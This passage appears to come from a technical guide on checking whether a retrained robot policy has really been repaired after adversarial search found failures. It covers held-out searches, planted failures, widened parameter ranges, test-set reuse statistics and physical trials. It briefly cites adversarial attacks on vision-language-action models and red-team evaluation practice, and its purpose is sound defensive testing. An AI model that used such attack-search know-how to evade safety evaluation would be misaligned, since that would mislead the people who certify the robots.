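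The held-out search is easier to interpret if it changes only the search method or only the scenarios. Running a different method on the same Θ shows whether the original search missed failures. Testing a new scenario family, such as pushes after training on plug shapes, shows how far the repair generalises. A tester who changes both and finds 15 failures cannot tell whether the old search was weak or the new scenarios were harder.

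### Checking the searches

Planting a failure comes after the held-out search. The combined policy is π′ almost everywhere, so a search for the planted region may also find real failures of π′. If the developer saw those failures and retrained on them before the held-out search, that search would no longer be independent.

Widening the limits needs a common scale for parameters with different units. Let mᵢ be the usual value of parameter i and rᵢ the largest deviation in the original test. The widened set is

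Θ(s) = { θ : |θᵢ − mᵢ| ≤ s · rᵢ for every i },

with impossible values such as negative friction left out. The original test uses s = 1. The tester raises s until π′ fails and reports the smallest s at which a search found a failure. Classifiers must fall to guessing once the bound allows a plain grey image. Robots have no such universal point, but a push stronger than the motors can resist serves the same purpose.

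The worst score in the set cannot improve as s grows, but the worst score that a search finds can, because the same search budget has to cover a larger set. With 25 parameters, going from s = 1 to s = 1.5 makes the set about 25,000 times larger. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they spread out the distribution of object rotations that their search had found. With a tenfold spread, π₀.₅'s failure rate on one group of tasks fell from 98% to 18%. The remedy is to start each wider search from both the worst scenarios of the narrower one and new random points.

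The budget curve needs no extra rollouts, because the tester only has to record when each failure appeared. Liu and colleagues' search tried ten scenarios in each of 50 rounds. On that same group of tasks, the failure rate rose from 18% at the start to 93% after 40 rounds. The tester also has to measure the curve on π′ itself, because a budget that was large enough for π may be too small for π′. In the tests with hazards, Zhang and colleagues' search levelled off early against one VLA model but was still improving against another.

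Testing on physical hardware matters most for measuring safety violations. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and physical results for 12 combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 rollouts per combination in each setting. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. Some of that gap may be noise, and a human operator judged the physical runs while a program judged the simulated ones. Even so, a tester who finds that simulated success rates match physical ones cannot assume that violation rates will match too.

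*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes track tests of scenarios that a self-driving car had failed or passed in simulation. The car broke the safety rule in five of eight runs of two scenarios that it had failed in simulation. It never broke the rule in the clearly safe scenarios, but broke it once in a scenario that had been only marginally safe. In one run the minimum distance was 1.94 m, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Repeated runs of another scenario gave minimum distances from 3 to 14 m. Testers should therefore include narrow passes in the physical sample and run each scenario several times.

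### Keeping one search untouched

If the held-out search finds 15 failures and the developer retrains on them, the search results have influenced the policy, so running that search again is no more independent a test than rerunning the original one. The held-out search also loses its independence, though more slowly, if the developer never trains on the 15 failures but uses the failure count to choose between retrained copies.

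The same problem occurs in data science when a test set is reused. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes competitions in which entrants submit many models and see their scores on one test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on unused data, which often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the possible error in measured performance when k models are tested on the same n cases. The error is on the order of √(log k / n) if the models don't depend on the test results, and can reach the order of √(k / n) if each model builds on earlier results. For 20 models and 500 cases, these are about 8 and 20 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. In practice the error is usually smaller, because successive models make many of the same mistakes, and retrained copies of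 one policy may do so too. But these formulas apply to average performance on a fixed set of cases, so they don't limit the error in a search for the worst case.

One way to protect a held-out test is to reveal less about its results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method for reusing a test set more safely, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes revealing only whether a hypothesis passed. For a robot, a colleague outside the development team could run the held-out search and report only "pass" or "fail".

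This keeps the developer from training on the scenarios, but it doesn't stop lucky passes. Suppose the search misses the remaining failures 20% of the time, and the developer submits five retrained policies, none of them really repaired. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A pass on the fifth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, so the tester should report the number of attempts.

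It is safer to have several searches. Developers can use some freely and retrain on the failures these find. A colleague holds back the final search and fixes its method, settings, scenario ranges, seeds and budget before retraining starts. It runs once, against the policy the developers intend to use. If it finds failures that need repair, it becomes a development search, and the next version of the policy needs a new final search.

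Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept selection and testing apart in this way in *DMT-Attack*, which evaluates an attack on VLA models. For each model and each group of ten simulated tasks, they tried four versions of the attack, running each version once per task from starting arrangement 20. They then fixed every choice and tested the best version in 30 rollouts, using the same tasks from arrangements 30, 31 and 32.

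In a stricter experiment on π₀.₅, they also separated the tasks, selecting on five and testing on the other five. The attack spoiled 34.7% of the runs that the model completed without it, compared with 45.6% when selection and testing shared the same tasks. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because one of the rival attacks did better in the stricter experiment. Still, a tester whose robot will face new tasks should separate tasks as well as starting positions.

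Xia and colleagues locked the finished attack because they were testing an attack. A tester of a retrained policy should instead lock the search procedure and run it against π′ to generate new scenarios. Reusing scenarios found against π would make the final test another replay.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A search finds 40 failures of π, and the developer retrains on them. The resulting policy π′ passes 38 of the 40 on replay. The same search, rerun from scratch with the same budget, finds six failures of π′. A different search over the same Θ finds 15. When the tester plants a failure, the original search finds it in three of ten runs.

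The replay result shows that π′ has learned to handle nearly all the scenarios it trained on, but it doesn't show how many other failures remain.

The fall from 40 failures to six looks like a reduction of 85%, but the search may also have become worse at finding them. Suppose it used to find 90% of π's failures and now finds 30% of those of π′, as the planted runs suggest. The estimated totals are then

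40 / 0.9 ≈ 44 before retraining, and 6 / 0.3 = 20 afterwards,

a reduction of about 55%. The 90% is an assumption that the tester could check by planting failures in π as well, with a third policy that fails in the chosen region.

The overlap between the two fresh searches provides another estimate of the total number of failures. Suppose three of the six failures are also among the 15, which makes 18 different failures. The original search then found three of the other search's 15, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, the total is six divided by 0.2, or 30. This assumes that the searches find failures independently. If both tend to find the easy ones, the true total is higher.

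The tester cannot compare the 15 failures with the original 40, because different searches produced them. The tester can get a comparable count by running the second search on π. If it found 60 failures there, the fall to 15 would be good evidence of a repair. If it found 16, retraining would have fixed little beyond the failures it trained on.

More runs of the original search would help only slowly. If it really finds the planted failure 30% of the time, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is

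0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

With nine runs, the chance that all of them miss falls to 4%. But that figure assumes a 30% success rate, which is a rough estimate from three successes in ten tries, with an exact 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. Across that interval, the chance that five runs all miss ranges from 71% to 0.5%.

If the six and the 15 failures recur with fresh seeds, the tester may claim the following:

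- π′ passes 38 of the 40 failures that the first search found in π.
- The original search finds fewer failures in π′ than in π for the same budget, six instead of 40.
- π′ still fails in at least 15 known scenarios within Θ.
- The original search misses most planted failures, so its count of six is probably too low.

These results don't support a claim that retraining fixed 95% of the failures or made them 85% rarer. They also don't give the probability of failure in everyday use, which requires scenarios drawn at random from the conditions the robot will meet. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) says that even for autonomous vehicles, fundamental questions remain about when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk.

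### What to report

The claims above are useful to others only if they can repeat the tests. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the code and the exact trained model they evaluated, because training the model again may produce different behavior. For a robot policy, the release should also include the simulator version, the ranges in Θ, the failure rule, and the scenario and seed for every failure.

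The report should list every search, including those that found no failures, with its settings, how the tester chose them and how many rollouts it used. It should also identify the searches that influenced retraining and give the number of policy versions tested with the final search. It should include the success rate on planted failures for each search that found no failure. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. Their advice also applies to testing robot policies, because ten variants of one evolutionary search may all miss the same failure.

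### When rollouts are scarce

If one search takes 500 rollouts, the full procedure takes 9,000 before any tuning: 2,000 to run the original and held-out searches on both policies, 5,000 for ten planted runs and 2,000 for four widened searches. Tuning can take far more. The study with 432 attack settings tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, counting three types of attack and repeated seeds.

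Fixing the rules and plotting the budget curve need no extra rollouts. Widening does, but bisection reduces the number of searches. With 15 possible values of s, the tester starts in the middle and halves the range each time, which takes four searches instead of 15.

Failures found for other policies are also an easy source of test scenarios. Zhang and colleagues optimised hazardous scenes against one VLA model and tried them on others. On average, the optimised scenes raised the rate of unsafe behaviour in those models by about ten percentage points over the original scenes. The scenes usually worked best on the model they were optimised against, so they are good starting points for a search but cannot replace one.

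With only 2,000 simulated rollouts, a sensible division might be:

| Check | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios, 100 for each policy | 200 |
| Replay of 40 old failures, once for each policy | 80 |
| Held-out search against π′ | 500 |
| Two planted runs of that search | 1,000 |
| Reruns of new failures with fresh seeds | 220 |

This plan does not rerun the original search. Retraining is more likely to have made remaining failures harder to find with that search than with one not used in the retraining, so the held-out search is the better use of 500 rollouts. But the tester loses the direct comparison with the original 40 failures.

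Two planted runs can expose a badly broken search, though they cannot measure its detection rate precisely. A search that finds such failures 90% of the time will miss both only 1% of the time. The planted runs also serve as extra searches of π′, because any failure they find outside the planted region is real. The tester should cut the widened searches before the planted runs, since a search can find the obvious failures in a very wide Θ and still miss a small one within the original limits.

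Physical trials are usually the scarcest. With ten available, a tester might run two failures and three narrow passes from simulation twice each on the real robot. Ten trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but if a narrow pass fails both times, that is reason enough to distrust the simulated passes and correct the simulator before running more rollouts in it.
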